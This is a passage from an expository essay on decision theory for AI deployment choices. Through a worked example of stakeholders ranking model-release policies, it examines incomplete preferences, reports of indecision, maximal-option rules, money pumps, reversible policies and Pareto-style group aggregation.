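Asking each question repeatedly gives the analyst more data, but the formula may then fit the answers badly. Suppose again that Ana answers each question with a weight drawn uniformly at random from her range of 0.8 to 1.5. She will pick G over L 57% of the time, G+ over L 71% of the time, and G+ over G every time. No set of scores fits all three figures, because scores that reproduce the first two imply that she picks G+ over G only 65% of the time.

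Her answers can even be circular. If she happens to use a weight of 1.1 for one question and 1.4 for another, she may pick G over L, L over G+, and G+ over G. This happens in about 16% of passes through the three pairs. Her own ranking is not circular, because she does not rank L against either form of general release.

### A consistent person who looks careless

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a general result of this kind. Their person judges options by two scores and cannot rank a pair when the scores disagree. If someone forces her to choose, she mixes the two scores and picks the option with the higher total. She has a usual mix in mind but does not apply it in exactly the same way each time. Her choices then approximately follow this formula:

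P(x over y) ≈ Φ(D / (τ × S))

D is x's lead over y under her usual mix, and S is how much that lead differs between her two scores. τ measures how much her mix varies from one answer to the next. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

Ana's two scores could be those at the ends of her range. At a weight of 0.8, G leads L by 2.0, and at 1.5 it trails by 1.5, so S is 3.5. If she usually counts the two scores equally, G leads by 0.25. With τ at 0.1, she will pick G about 76% of the time and L the rest. But G+ leads G by 0.5 on both scores, so S is zero and she picks G+ every time.

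An analyst who assumes a single score would call this person boundedly rational, meaning that she tries to choose well but makes errors. Benavoli and colleagues regard her as fully rational because she changes her answer only where her scores conflict. They contrast her with someone who has one score and cannot perceive small differences, like the coffee drinker with the grains of sugar. The drinker may also change answers when asked the same question again, but does so by mistake.

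Benavoli and colleagues model a software assistant that can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or hand the decision back to the person. If the assistant works from one fixed estimate of how the person scores the options and treats her changing answers as errors, handing the decision back is never its best option. They show that this problem disappears if the person is rational and can report that two options are incomparable.

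The proof depends on an assumption about how people choose under pressure. The paper does not test this assumption in an experiment, though it does point to other mechanisms that produce similar behaviour. But some people may settle every conflict the same way, for example by always picking the less harmful option. Their answers would be consistent, and the analyst would see a complete ranking with no sign that anything was missing. This is worse for a group consulting stakeholders than getting inconsistent answers, which at least give it a reason to ask more questions.

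### Conflict and indifference within one person

Flanigan and Si (2026) study both kinds of person in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They assume that someone judges an automated decision rule by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. When deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare, for example, she might want both to save as many people as possible and to protect her family. Each priority has a weight and gives a complete ranking of the possible rules.

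Most models would combine these priorities into one score. Flanigan and Si instead add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. Call the totals s⁺ for x and s⁻ for y. The person's state then depends on two thresholds:

- **Indifference:** s⁺ + s⁻ is below the first threshold. Neither option has much in its favour over the other, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.
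- **Conflict:** s⁺ + s⁻ reaches the first threshold, but the difference between them is less than a set fraction of their sum. Both options have strong support, as when she must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers.
- **Preference:** the sum reaches the first threshold and one side leads by at least the set fraction.

Suppose a stakeholder gives equal weight to a unit of benefit and a unit of harm. G has six more units of benefit than L, and L has five fewer units of harm than G. After scaling, s⁺ is about 0.29 for G and s⁻ is about 0.24 for L. With both thresholds at 0.25, she is in conflict because the sum of 0.53 is large enough to matter and the lead of 0.05 is much less than a quarter of that sum.

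She counts as indifferent between G+ and G in this model because the difference is so small, even though G+ is better on benefit and no worse on harm. "Indifference" here therefore does not mean a tie. A group that borrowed these categories might conclude that a modest safeguard fund had no value to her, when she had only found the improvement too slight to report.

Flanigan and Si prove that their model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula when both thresholds are zero, which rules out conflict and indifference, and when every case can be judged on each priority separately from all the other cases. The formula therefore assumes that people can always decide.

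### What forced answers cost in simulations

Flanigan and Si ran computer simulations to estimate what is lost under that assumption. A program had to learn how a simulated person would choose among five candidates for a benefit. Each candidate had five features, which in a real case might include age or number of dependants, and the person had one priority for each feature. They repeated the exercise with 40 sets of randomly drawn weights.

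When the simulated person could decide, she answered according to the Bradley-Terry formula. When she was in conflict or indifferent, she still had to choose, and the researchers tried three ways of making that choice. They measured the resulting losses as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst available options.

| What she does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
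|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her weightiest priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because a program can estimate the weights wrongly and still pick the right candidate most of the time. The errors in its estimates were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, compared with almost none when the person followed the formula throughout.

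Two of the behaviours also biased the estimates in a consistent direction. When the person fell back on her most important priority, the program overestimated its weight in 38 of 40 runs. When she favoured candidates like herself, the program gave too much weight to the features she shared with them in 35 of 40 runs. If stakeholders settle hard comparisons by thinking of people like themselves, a company could end up with a policy that favours such people, even though nobody had argued for it.

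A group deciding on one release should pay attention to the worst case as well as the average. A program that allocates thousands of kidneys will make small errors on most days and large ones rarely, but a company that decides once whether to release a model has no later cases to average out a bad result. However, the worst-case figures come from a search for the most damaging input, so they do not measure how likely such a result is.

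### How much an "undecided" answer adds

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated person say that she was undecided. One program used these answers, and another discarded them. A third received only forced choices, which followed the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly even when the person was undecided. Flanigan and Si measured errors in the estimated weights on a scale from 0 to 2.

With both thresholds at 0.4, the program that used indecision brought its error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and to 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, the program with ideal forced choices still had an error of 0.16, so it needed more than four times as many questions to get below 0.05. The program that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

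The choices the programs would make differed even more. After 25 questions, the average loss was 0.03% for the program that used indecision, 1.2% for the one with forced choices and 1.8% for the one that threw answers away. With both thresholds at 0.6, the figures were 0.03%, 0.8% and 5.4%. A group that treats blank or "pass" answers as missing data is therefore using the weakest of these methods, and the answers it keeps come disproportionately from the questions people found easy.

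An undecided answer helps because it puts both a lower and an upper bound on the stakeholder's weight. Suppose a stakeholder has an exact weight w and reports conflict between G and L when the model's thresholds are 0.25. Her weight must then lie between 0.72 and 2. A forced choice of G would suggest only that her weight was below 1.2, and some of those choices would be noise.

The program learned almost as fast when the person gave a general "undecided" answer as when she distinguished conflict from indifference. It also learned almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds. At the highest thresholds, where she was undecided about most questions, the program did better with ideal forced choices than with reports of indecision. Flanigan and Si consider that comparison the least realistic, because it assumes that someone who can hardly ever decide will still answer without bias.

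These results come from simulations that favour the "undecided" option in two ways, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. Simulated people report their views accurately apart from some noise, whereas real people might tick "undecided" to save effort. The program also picks each question for the information it will yield, and a fixed questionnaire might gain less from the option.

A more basic difficulty for a group that includes Ana is that every simulated person has one exact set of weights, even when she is in conflict, and the researchers count the program as successful if it finds them. That may suit Ben, who believes his range contains a weight he has yet to discover, but Ana denies that hers does. If the program settled on 1.1 for her, it would have completed her ranking, not described it more accurately. The simulations therefore measure how well forced choices and reports of indecision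 recover a complete ranking, but not what is lost when no such ranking exists.

Flanigan and Si do not claim that the rule with the highest total score is the one the person most wants. They also show how to compare whole rules with the same method they use for single cases, so two rules can remain in conflict. A group using their approach could stop there and report the conflict without estimating an exact weight.

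### People who could say that they were undecided

The simulations assume that people experience indecision and can report it. Research on kidney allocation gives some support for this. In *Indecision Modeling* (2021), Duncan McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between possible recipients and let them answer that they were undecided. According to Flanigan and Si, participants frequently did. McElfresh and colleagues proposed several mathematical models of when people give this answer, some based on how desirable the two options are and others on how much they differ.

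In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed people as they talked through such choices. One participant compared a patient who would live ten more years and had one dependant with a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. The participant said that ten years could mean a parent left behind a young adult rather than a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

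Flanigan and Si used a language model to help mark signs of indecision in the transcripts of 20 interviews, each covering three comparisons. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs in two or more comparisons in 8. The signs included statements that the choice was difficult, but also hedging and self-correction, which people may show while explaining a decision they are sure of. The 18 interviews are therefore better evidence that people find these choices hard than that they would decline to make them.

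The experiments show that many people will use an "undecided" option if they have one, and the interviews suggest that at least some people have substantial reasons on both sides. Neither result establishes that a participant's incompleteness was assertive. As with the laboratory gambles, the researchers would have had to ask about that separately. Someone who dreads deciding may still think that one patient has the better claim, and someone who ticks "undecided" may expect to decide after more thought.

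### Judgements about a whole policy

Even when people can make every choice, their answers leave out some judgements if what they want in one case depends on what the rule does in others. In Flanigan and Si's example, a rule assigns each of two goods to one of two people. Someone who cares about equality wants each person to receive one good. If an analyst asks her who should get the first good, she has no answer until she knows who will get the second.

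Half of the possible rules give her a reason to favour one person, and the other half give her an equally strong reason to favour the other, so these reasons cancel out. If she also has a slight wish to help a relative, her answers will reflect only that wish, and the analyst will infer a rule that gives the relative both goods. The result gets worse the more she cares about equality. Flanigan and Si prove that in such a case no number of questions about single assignments can reveal how much weight she gives to equality.

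The same could happen in a consultation about deployment. A stakeholder may want two regions to have equal access to a company's models but not mind which region gets which model first. If the company asks her about each release separately, it may wrongly conclude that she has no view, or record only a minor preference for her own region. It should ask her about the whole programme of releases instead.

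Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words before they compare options, and then using those priorities to interpret their choices. They have not yet tested the method. Someone would still have to translate a phrase such as "equal access" into a formula, and the stakeholder might not know which formula she meant.

### Can software recognise an unranked pair?

Wang argues that the software that uses stakeholders' answers has a problem too. Current AI agents, he says, cannot tell an unranked pair, which he calls incommensurable, from a tie. He calls this the Identification Problem, and his argument covers the two usual ways of programming a system to pursue several objectives.

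In the first, the system adds up the objectives, giving each a weight. For example, the planning software in a self-driving car combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single cost and picks the route with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a considered moral judgement. Every route receives a number, so for any two routes the software either ranks one higher or ties them, and no single weight would let it reproduce Ana's ranking.

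The second way is to list the Pareto-optimal options and leave the choice among them to someone else. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues did this for liver transplants. They simulated hundreds of ways to distribute organs and identified those where reducing deaths, regional inequality or transport distance would mean doing worse on another measure. As in the apples and oranges example, such a list does not show whether a person finds two options equal, cannot rank them or, as with L and H, prefers one.

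The argument is sound for both methods, but Wang concedes that it may not apply directly to language models, because a chatbot can consider several objectives and say that a choice is hard. He replies that the chatbot is predicting text rather than making a choice, and that it has no wish of its own to see Barcelona's architecture or save money in Lisbon. He adds that studies of how language models decide either assume complete preferences or look for conflicts between principles, which can occur even when one option is clearly better.

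The reply is less convincing for agents that act. Benavoli and colleagues mention customer-service agents, built on language models, that can grant a refund on the spot. The customer receives the money whether or not the agent has objectives of its own. A company that lets such a system make decisions needs to know whether the system will flag those whose options its staff consider unrankable, which depends on the system's outputs.

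Wang accepts that a language model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable. He doubts that it could in practice, because few people know the concept of incommensurability and most data do not distinguish it from uncertainty or indifference. He thinks that adding an "incommensurable" box to a questionnaire would help only if respondents could use it correctly, and that relying on a few experts would be undemocratic.

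The evidence supports only part of this doubt. In the laboratory, people without philosophical training used "the same" and "I don't know how I rank" differently, so ordinary respondents can distinguish indifference from at least some other states. But they have not yet shown that they can distinguish uncertainty from a considered judgement that no ranking exists. A language model trained on their answers could learn to predict hesitation and might label Ben and Ana alike.

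Wang's own proposal shows that an agent can use weighted sums and still recognise hard choices. The agent contains several scoring models, each with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If the models' top options differ, it reports a hard choice. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person in two minds to a jury whose members have different but permissible rankings.

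Two scoring models, with weights of 0.8 and 1.5, would reproduce Ana's ranking of the four options. Both would rank G+ above G and put H last, but one would rank L above both forms of general release and the other would rank it below both. They would also pass the small-improvement test, since adding the safeguard fund would not remove this difference. The limitation Wang identifies therefore applies to agents with a single score, and he agrees that it is potentially solvable.

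Wang has not built or tested the ensemble. Someone has to choose the weights, and a wider spread will leave more pairs unranked. The ensemble's output also does not show why the weights differ. Engineers already use sets of weights when they believe that one set is correct but do not know which, whereas Wang assumes that no single correct set exists. Ben and Ana differ in the same way, but two ensembles with the same weights would give the same output for both, so the designers would have to record which assumption they had made.

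Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. In his sense, an agent resolves a hard choice when it starts with no preference and forms one through deliberation that changes its own priorities. Software can easily pick an option at random or fall back on one set of weights, but Wang counts neither as a resolution. Some systems can adjust their own objectives, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes.

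Wang gives reasons for and against removing this limit and does not take a side. An agent free to revise its priorities might adopt ones that conflict with those of the people it serves, and its decisions would be harder to explain. The agent could instead pick arbitrarily or hand the choice to a person, but an arbitrary pick does not suit every hard choice, and a car in traffic may have no time to ask anyone. Where neither alternative works, Wang sees some reason to let the agent resolve the choice itself. A company deciding whether to release a model usually has time to ask people, so it has little excuse for letting software choose between two options that Ana has declined to rank.

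## How can a group choose when no option is best?

A company that doesn't let its software make the decision still has to make it. Suppose the group adopts Ana's ranking of the four options, which places G+ above G and every kind of release above H, but leaves L unranked against both G and G+. The group then has to choose even though no option ranks above all the others.

### Best options and maximal options

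Sen works with two sets. If S is the menu of available options:

- The best set contains every x in S such that x ≽ y for all y in S.
- The maximal set contains every x in S such that y ≻ x for no y in S.

An option is best if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better than it. On Ana's ranking, neither G+ nor L is at least as good as the other, so the best set is empty. The maximal set contains both, because no option is better than either of them. It excludes G because G+ is better, and H because every other option is better.

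Four results that go back to Sen connect the two sets:

- Every best option is maximal, because x ≽ y rules out y ≻ x. Ana's ranking shows that the reverse does not hold.
- A finite menu always has a maximal option as long as strict preference never runs in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. This is Theorem 5.2 of Sen's 1997 paper.
- If a ranking is transitive and the menu has a best option, the two sets are the same. Should evidence narrow Ben's range to 1.0–1.15, G+ would become best for him and L would stop being maximal.
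- The maximal options are exactly those that would be best if every unranked pair were a tie. This is Theorem 5.4.

Sen's rule lets the group choose any maximal option, which can include an option that does not rank first at any acceptable weight. For example, a staged release, M, might have a benefit of 6.5 and a harm of 3. At a weight of 0.8 it beats L by 4.1 to 3.2, and at 1.5 it beats G+ by 2.0 to 1.5. Ana cannot rank it against either, so it is maximal. But at every weight, either G+ or L scores higher than M. Even at 1.3, where both score 2.7, M scores only 2.6.

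Levi's rule, which admits an option only if it ranks first under some permissible way of scoring, excludes M. Ben has good reason to agree with Levi, because he thinks one weight is correct and M is not the best choice whichever weight that is. Ana might still welcome M as a compromise between two goods she refuses to trade at a fixed rate.

### Buridan's ass and the cost of doing nothing

Sen defends his rule with his version of Buridan's ass, in which the donkey cannot rank the haystacks. Neither haystack is best, but each is better than starving, so both are maximal. *Optimization and Beyond* quotes Sen's slogan that "only an ass will wait for optimization". Similarly, if the company postpones release until somebody ranks G+ against L, it chooses H in the meantime, and Ana ranks H below both.

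This argument works only when doing nothing is worse than the alternatives. If Ana had been unable to rank H against any other option, H would have been maximal too, and the company could have defended holding the model back.

*Optimization and Beyond* rejects Sen's reading of the story. It argues that the cost of starving gives the donkey a reason to rank the haystacks as equal, which would make both best. But the donkey avoids that cost whichever haystack it eats, so the cost has no bearing on how the two compare. Similarly, if H became ten times worse, another small improvement to the safeguard fund would still not lead Ana to rank G+ above L. If G+ and L had become equal, that improvement would have put G+ ahead.

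The paper also objects that Sen's rule makes hard choices disappear. In *Sophie's Choice*, Sophie cannot rank saving one child above saving the other, so both options are maximal and the rule permits either. The paper defines a hard choice as one that a person has no rationally justified way to make, and it takes Sophie's to be a clear case. It then proves that three claims cannot all be true:

- Some choices are hard.
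- Adding an option to a menu cannot create a hard choice if the original menu was not hard and the person could justifiably choose between the new option and any option she might have picked before.
- A menu with a maximal option is not hard.

The proof builds up a menu one option at a time. Every menu of one or two options has a maximal option, so by the third claim, choosing from it is not hard. By the second claim, adding a third option, or any later one, cannot create a hard choice. So no choice is hard, which contradicts the first claim.

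The proof is valid, but the first claim is easier to give up than the paper suggests. Sophie's choice is terrible because she loses a child whichever way she decides, and it remains terrible even if both decisions are rationally permissible. A company could likewise be justified in choosing L and still regret the benefits its users will miss.

### Rewriting unranked pairs as ties

Theorem 5.4 seems to let the group record every unranked pair as a tie and then pick any option that comes out best. Sen suggested reading his rule this way, as did the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. The Pareto-extension rule, which combines several people's rankings, also turns unranked pairs into ties.

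For a single choice, the shortcut gives the right answer. In the rewritten ranking, G ties with L, L ties with G+, and G+ still beats G, so the best options are G+ and L. But ties are no longer transitive, since G and G+ both tie with L but not with each other.

Mistaking these pairs for ties can cost money. *Optimization and Beyond* describes someone who prefers x to y, is indifferent between z and either of them, and loses money through a series of trades. Suppose the company plans G and pays €100,000 to upgrade to G+. A business partner then offers it €25,000 to switch to L. The company treats L and G+ as tied, so any bonus should be enough, and it accepts. It then accepts another €25,000 to switch from L to G. It is back at G and has lost €50,000. Had the company recorded the pairs as unranked, it could have refused both payments, because a small bonus need not make one option in an unranked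 pair better than the other.

### Strong maximality

Some rankings contain both real ties and unranked pairs. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that Sen's rule can then permit too much. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only approximately:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
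| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges of marks do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English marks overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal, because each is better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their marks overlap in both subjects. Her ranking is not transitive, but Bradley thinks it is reasonable given what she knows.

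If the teacher has one prize to award, Sen's rule lets her give it to Ann or Carol. Bradley objects that the teacher ranks Carol equal to Bob, whom she cannot choose because Ann beats him. Under his own rule, strong maximality, the teacher first removes every student whom another student beats. She then removes anyone who ties with a removed student and repeats this second step until no more students are removed, which leaves only Ann.

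Strong maximality is stricter than Sen's rule but less strict than requiring a best option. Bradley proves that it always permits at least one option from a finite menu if and only if the ranking is Suzumura consistent. A ranking is Suzumura consistent when no chain of "at least as good as" judgements that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

On Ana's ranking, strong maximality gives the same answer as Sen's rule, because her ranking is transitive. If x ties with y and z beats y, transitivity puts z above x, so the first round would already have eliminated x. But if someone has rewritten her unranked pairs as ties, strong maximality eliminates every policy and leaves the company with nothing to choose. It eliminates G and H first, then L because it ties with G, and then G+ because it ties with L.

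The rule also has a drawback for rankings like the teacher's. If Ann and Carol were the only candidates, the teacher could choose either. If Bob enters too, the rule eliminates Carol, even though Bob cannot win. In a company, someone who disliked a policy could eliminate it by proposing another that tied with it and lost to a third.

### A series of permitted steps

Companies often revise their deployment policies, and a series of revisions can leave a company with a worse policy than it started with, even if each revision is permitted. Suppose the company has adopted G+, moves to L in March, and moves from L to G in September. Sen's rule permits both steps because L is unranked against both forms of general release. But the company ends up with G when it could have kept G+.

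Chang described a case with this structure in 1997, and Gustafsson analyses it at length in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A money pump is a series of trades that a person is willing to make one by one but that leaves her with less than she could have kept for free. Nothing forces the group to complete the series, so anyone hoping to profit from it might find that the group stopped at L. But a company can lose out without anyone exploiting it. If it tosses a fair coin between G+ and L in March and, if L wins, tosses again between L and G in September, it has a one in four chance of ending with G. The people at the September meeting may not know that the company gave up G+ in March.

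To prevent such losses, Thornley (2023) proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has turned down. The company may still move from G+ to L, but it may not then move to G. The rule is meant to show that advanced AI systems could avoid these losses without complete preferences. A committee could follow the same rule if its minutes recorded the options it had turned down.

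The rule does not require the company to act against its ranking, because L does not rank below G. Thornley proves this for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. An unexpected change, however, can leave only options that the rule forbids. Suppose that after the move to L, the firm that vets users goes bankrupt, leaving only G and H. Both rank below G+, so the rule forbids both, and the company would have to set the rule aside and take G.

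Gustafsson objects to this kind of repair because it gives weight to a sunk cost. By September G+ is no longer available, so the group should consider only L and G, and choosing G is not a mistake. In his view, the group's mistake was giving up G+ in March. That could not lead to anything better than G+ and might lead to something worse, so the group should have been cautious and kept it.

But he also shows that this caution can force a group into a loss. Let G− be a general release slightly worse than G, and L− a limited release slightly worse than L, with neither change large enough to rank a limited release against a general one. The company knows in advance that it will face these proposals:

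| Meeting | If the group accepts | If the group refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It adopts G | It goes on to meeting 2 |
| 2 | It adopts G− | It goes on to meeting 3 |
| 3 | It adopts L | It goes on to meeting 4 |
| 4 | It adopts L− | It keeps G+ |

A cautious group reasons backwards from the last meeting. At meeting 4 it might choose either option. At meeting 3 it should accept L, since refusing could lead to L− but not to anything better than L. Meeting 2 is then a choice between G− and L, and the group might choose either. At meeting 1 it should accept G, since refusing could lead to G− but not to anything better than G. The group ends up with G, although it could have kept G+ by refusing every proposal.

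Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences, by which he means that people would arrive at a ranking of any two options if they compared them, even if they have no opinion about the pair yet. Ana has compared G+ and L and still does not rank them, so she does not meet his requirement.

A group that follows Thornley's rule avoids this loss. It would not accept L− at meeting 4 after refusing L at meeting 3, so it would keep G+. It also would not accept G− at meeting 2 after refusing G at meeting 1. Refusing G can therefore lead only to L or G+, and neither is worse than G.

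This reply succeeds only if the rule can be defended against the objection about sunk costs. People who commit the sunk cost fallacy choose something they consider worse because of what they have already spent. A group that keeps L because it once turned down G+ does not consider L worse than G. It is using its history to choose between options that its ranking leaves unordered. Gustafsson may be right that choosing G in September would not be irrational, but a company can adopt Thornley's rule as a procedure without claiming that rationality requires it.

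The rule may also, in effect, complete the ranking, because after giving up G+ for L, the company has to act as if L ranked above G. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, responds with dynamic strong maximality, which extends Bradley's rule to sequences of choices by comparing whole plans. In March the company would have three plans: keep G+, move to L and stay there, or move to L and then to G. The company rejects the third plan at the start because it leads to G, which is worse than G+. Petersen shows that dynamic strong maximality always prevents such losses, whereas applying Bradley's rule at each step while reasoning backwards does not.

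Petersen argues that an agent can follow a plan without having a complete ranking. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water may pick one arbitrarily and walk towards it. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, but the mule still does not prefer that option. If options appear that an agent had never considered, some gaps in its ranking may close in practice, but Petersen proves that this can happen only to a limited extent.

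A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* tentatively replies that this defines the problem in the wrong way, so the proofs establish something of little use. If choosing a plan closes the gap, the rule only makes the gap close at the start. But a company that picked L for one model could still pick general release for the next, even if the outcomes were the same, which it could not do consistently if it had ranked L above general release.

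### When to wait

The rules so far treat the gap as fixed, which fits Ana's case but not Ben's. *Optimization and Beyond* gives the example of a doctor who cannot rank prescribing a drug mixture containing chloroquine for COVID-19 against withholding it. Trials have been inconclusive, and some studies have reported fatal heart problems. The paper argues that when further inquiry can close a gap, people should pursue it rather than treat the options as equally good. But patients may die while the doctor waits for results, so the harm from delay also matters.

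Let q be the probability that deliberation ranks the pair, v the loss from picking the wrong option, and c the cost of the delay. If the group tosses a coin now, it has a probability of q/2 of picking an option that deliberation would have shown to be worse. Its expected loss is therefore qv/2. Waiting avoids this loss but costs c, so waiting is better when:

qv/2 > c

Suppose v is 10 and c is 2. If q is 0.6 for Ben's gap, a coin toss has an expected loss of 3, compared with 2 for waiting, so the group should wait. For Ana, q is 0, so the group would lose 2 by waiting and gain nothing. The group breaks even when q is 0.4. It should therefore treat the same gap differently depending on whether the gap is tentative or assertive.

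The group may also expect that one option will probably rank highest if a ranking emerges. If there is an 80% chance that this option would be G+, the group can pick G+ now, with an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. This is less than the expected loss from waiting.

Waiting usually becomes less valuable after a round of study fails. Suppose the group thinks there is a 75% chance that study can close Ben's gap and, if it can, an 80% chance that any one round will do so. Then q starts at 0.6. If the first round leaves Ben undecided, the chance that his gap can close falls to 37.5%, and q falls to 0.3. Another round would save 1.5 on average and cost 2, so the group should stop and pick an option, even if Ben still expects an answer eventually.

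The formula assumes that, once the pair is ranked, the group can measure v on the same scale as c, which requires more than knowing which option is better. Ben's scores would give a figure, but it depends on his final weight. G+ leads L by 1.5 at a weight of 1.0, and L leads G+ by 0.5 at a weight of 1.4. The loss from delay also depends on his weight, because delay forgoes benefits and prevents harms, so he may be unable to say whether waiting is worthwhile. Comparing average losses also assumes a way of handling chance that people with incomplete rankings may not accept.

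### Policies that the company can reverse

Waiting is not the only way to keep the chance of correcting a mistake. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access later. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, other people can copy them and the developer cannot get the copies back. (These weights have nothing to do with the weight w that stakeholders give to harm.)

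Suppose general release means publishing the model, and the same figures apply to Ben's gap. Publishing by mistake would lose 10. Starting with L by mistake would lose only 2, because the company could publish once a ranking favoured it. If a ranking is equally likely to go either way, the expected losses are:

- Publish now: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- Wait: 2
- Start with L now: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

The company should start with L immediately, although nobody has shown that L is better. If it instead offered general access through its own servers, it could correct a mistaken choice of either policy. If both mistakes were about equally hard to correct, it could toss a coin between the policies right away.

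Withdrawing access can also harm customers who have come to rely on the model, and it does not undo past injuries or fraud. The larger the permanent share of the harm, the closer the loss from a reversible mistake is to v.

Ben's reason for favouring a reversible policy does not apply to Ana, who does not expect any inquiry to change how she compares these outcomes. She could still have a different reason to favour one, because the forecasts may be wrong. If general release turned out to bring 7 units of benefit instead of 10, she would rank L above it, but a company that had already published the model could not undo the release. But reversible policies also make it easier to drift from G+ to L and then to G, so a company that uses them needs a record of the options it has turned down.

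### Lots, votes and defaults

If the group decides not to wait, it has to settle on G+ or L without ranking them. Gustafsson notes that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this "picking" and reserve "choosing" for cases where a person prefers one option. A group can pick by drawing lots, holding a vote or following a default.

**Drawing lots** takes little effort, and if the draw is fair, nobody can influence the result. The group should include only the maximal options, since a draw among all four would select G or H half the time. It should draw once for a whole plan rather than again at every review, because repeated draws could move it from G+ to L to G. Some stakeholders may find a coin toss too casual for a decision that affects many people, as the mother of the twins did. Others may infer from the equal chances that the options are equally good, so the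 group should explain that this does not follow.

**Voting** takes account of preferences that drawing lots ignores. If people may abstain, Ana and Ben will do so, and Cleo's vote will decide for L. Suppose instead that everyone must vote, and that Ana and Ben each use a weight drawn uniformly at random from their range. Ana then votes for G+ with probability 5/7 and Ben with probability 3/4, so G+ wins about 54% of the time, even though Cleo, the only person who ranks the two options, prefers L. A group that votes should therefore allow abstentions. It may not want one person out of three to decide, but if it sets a minimum number of votes, it needs another method for when too few people vote.

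**Defaults** give the same answer each time. One default is to keep the current policy unless another beats it. This stops the company from drifting from G+ to L to G, but it can also block improvements. Suppose the company has adopted G and can set up the safeguard fund only after a period of limited access. To reach G+, it would first have to move to L, but L does not beat G, so the company stays with G. It could avoid this by comparing where whole plans end, as Petersen proposes. Before launch, the current policy is H, and both G+ and L beat it, so the default of keeping the current policy cannot decide between them.

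Another default is to take the maximal option with the least harm. This always selects L over G+, and it works for a first launch. But whoever writes this default decides in advance that harm will settle every case the ranking leaves open. Ana could accept it as a procedure without agreeing that L is better, if the group asks her before adopting it and does not later cite the result as her judgement.

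## What must a group ranking look like if it respects the judgement that options cannot be ranked?

So far the company has used Ana's ranking as the group's. If it wants a ranking that reflects all three stakeholders, it needs a ranking rule, which combines their separate rankings into one. The rule has to specify what the group may conclude when some people abstain.

### Counting an abstention

Most ranking rules start from the Pareto principle: if everyone judges x at least as good as y, so does the group. This settles most of the comparisons in the example. All three stakeholders judge G+ at least as good as G, and every form of release at least as good as H, so the group must too.

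The Pareto principle does not apply to G+ and L. Cleo judges L at least as good as G+, but Ana and Ben abstain, so the judgement is not unanimous. It therefore allows the group to rank L higher, rank G+ higher, call them equal or leave them unranked.

Ranking G+ higher would be strange, because none of the three thinks that G+ is at least as good as L. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, argue that this is also a form of agreement that a group should respect. They propose the Pareto\* principle, under which a group does not judge x at least as good as y if none of its members does. The group therefore cannot rank G+ above L or call the two equal, since either would mean judging G+ at least as good as L. It may still rank L higher or leave the pair unranked.

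Pareto\* adds little unless people can leave pairs unranked. If everyone had a complete ranking and no one judged x at least as good as y, then everyone would prefer y, and few people would want a group to override that.

Pareto\* is also too weak to use alone. A group that left every pair of options unranked would satisfy it, because the group would never judge one option at least as good as another. A group that adopts both principles must rank G+ strictly above G, because the Pareto principle requires it to judge G+ at least as good as G, and Pareto\* forbids it to judge G at least as good as G+.

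### When a complete ranking becomes impossible

If the company insists on a complete ranking, the group must rank L above G+, because it is not allowed to judge G+ at least as good as L. The same reasoning puts L above G. The group's ranking is then L, G+, G, H, which is Cleo's ranking. It contradicts no comparison that Ana or Ben made, but the company would have reached the same ranking if it had consulted only Cleo.

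Now suppose a better safeguard fund raises the benefit of G+ from 10.5 to 10.9. The weight below which G+ beats L then rises from 1.3 to 1.38. This threshold lies inside all three ranges, so even Cleo can no longer rank the pair. Pareto\* now applies in both directions:

- No one judges G+ at least as good as L, so the group does not.
- No one judges L at least as good as G+, so the group does not.

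A complete ranking must include at least one of these judgements, so it cannot satisfy Pareto\* when there is a pair that no one can rank, however many people the group consults.

The table shows how the outcome depends on the benefit of G+, with its harm fixed at 6. A dash marks an abstention.

| Benefit of G+ | Ana prefers | Ben prefers | Cleo prefers | A complete group ranking must put first |
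|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | L | L | L | L |
| 8 to 9 | – | L | L | L |
| 9 to 10.75 | – | – | L | L |
| 10.75 to 11 | – | – | – | No complete ranking is possible |
| 11 to 11.5 | – | G+ | – | G+ |
| Above 11.5 | G+ | G+ | G+ | G+ |

On either side of the row with three abstentions, one person's opinion determines the complete ranking. Cleo's opinion decides it in favour of L just below 10.75, and Ben's decides it in favour of G+ just above 11.

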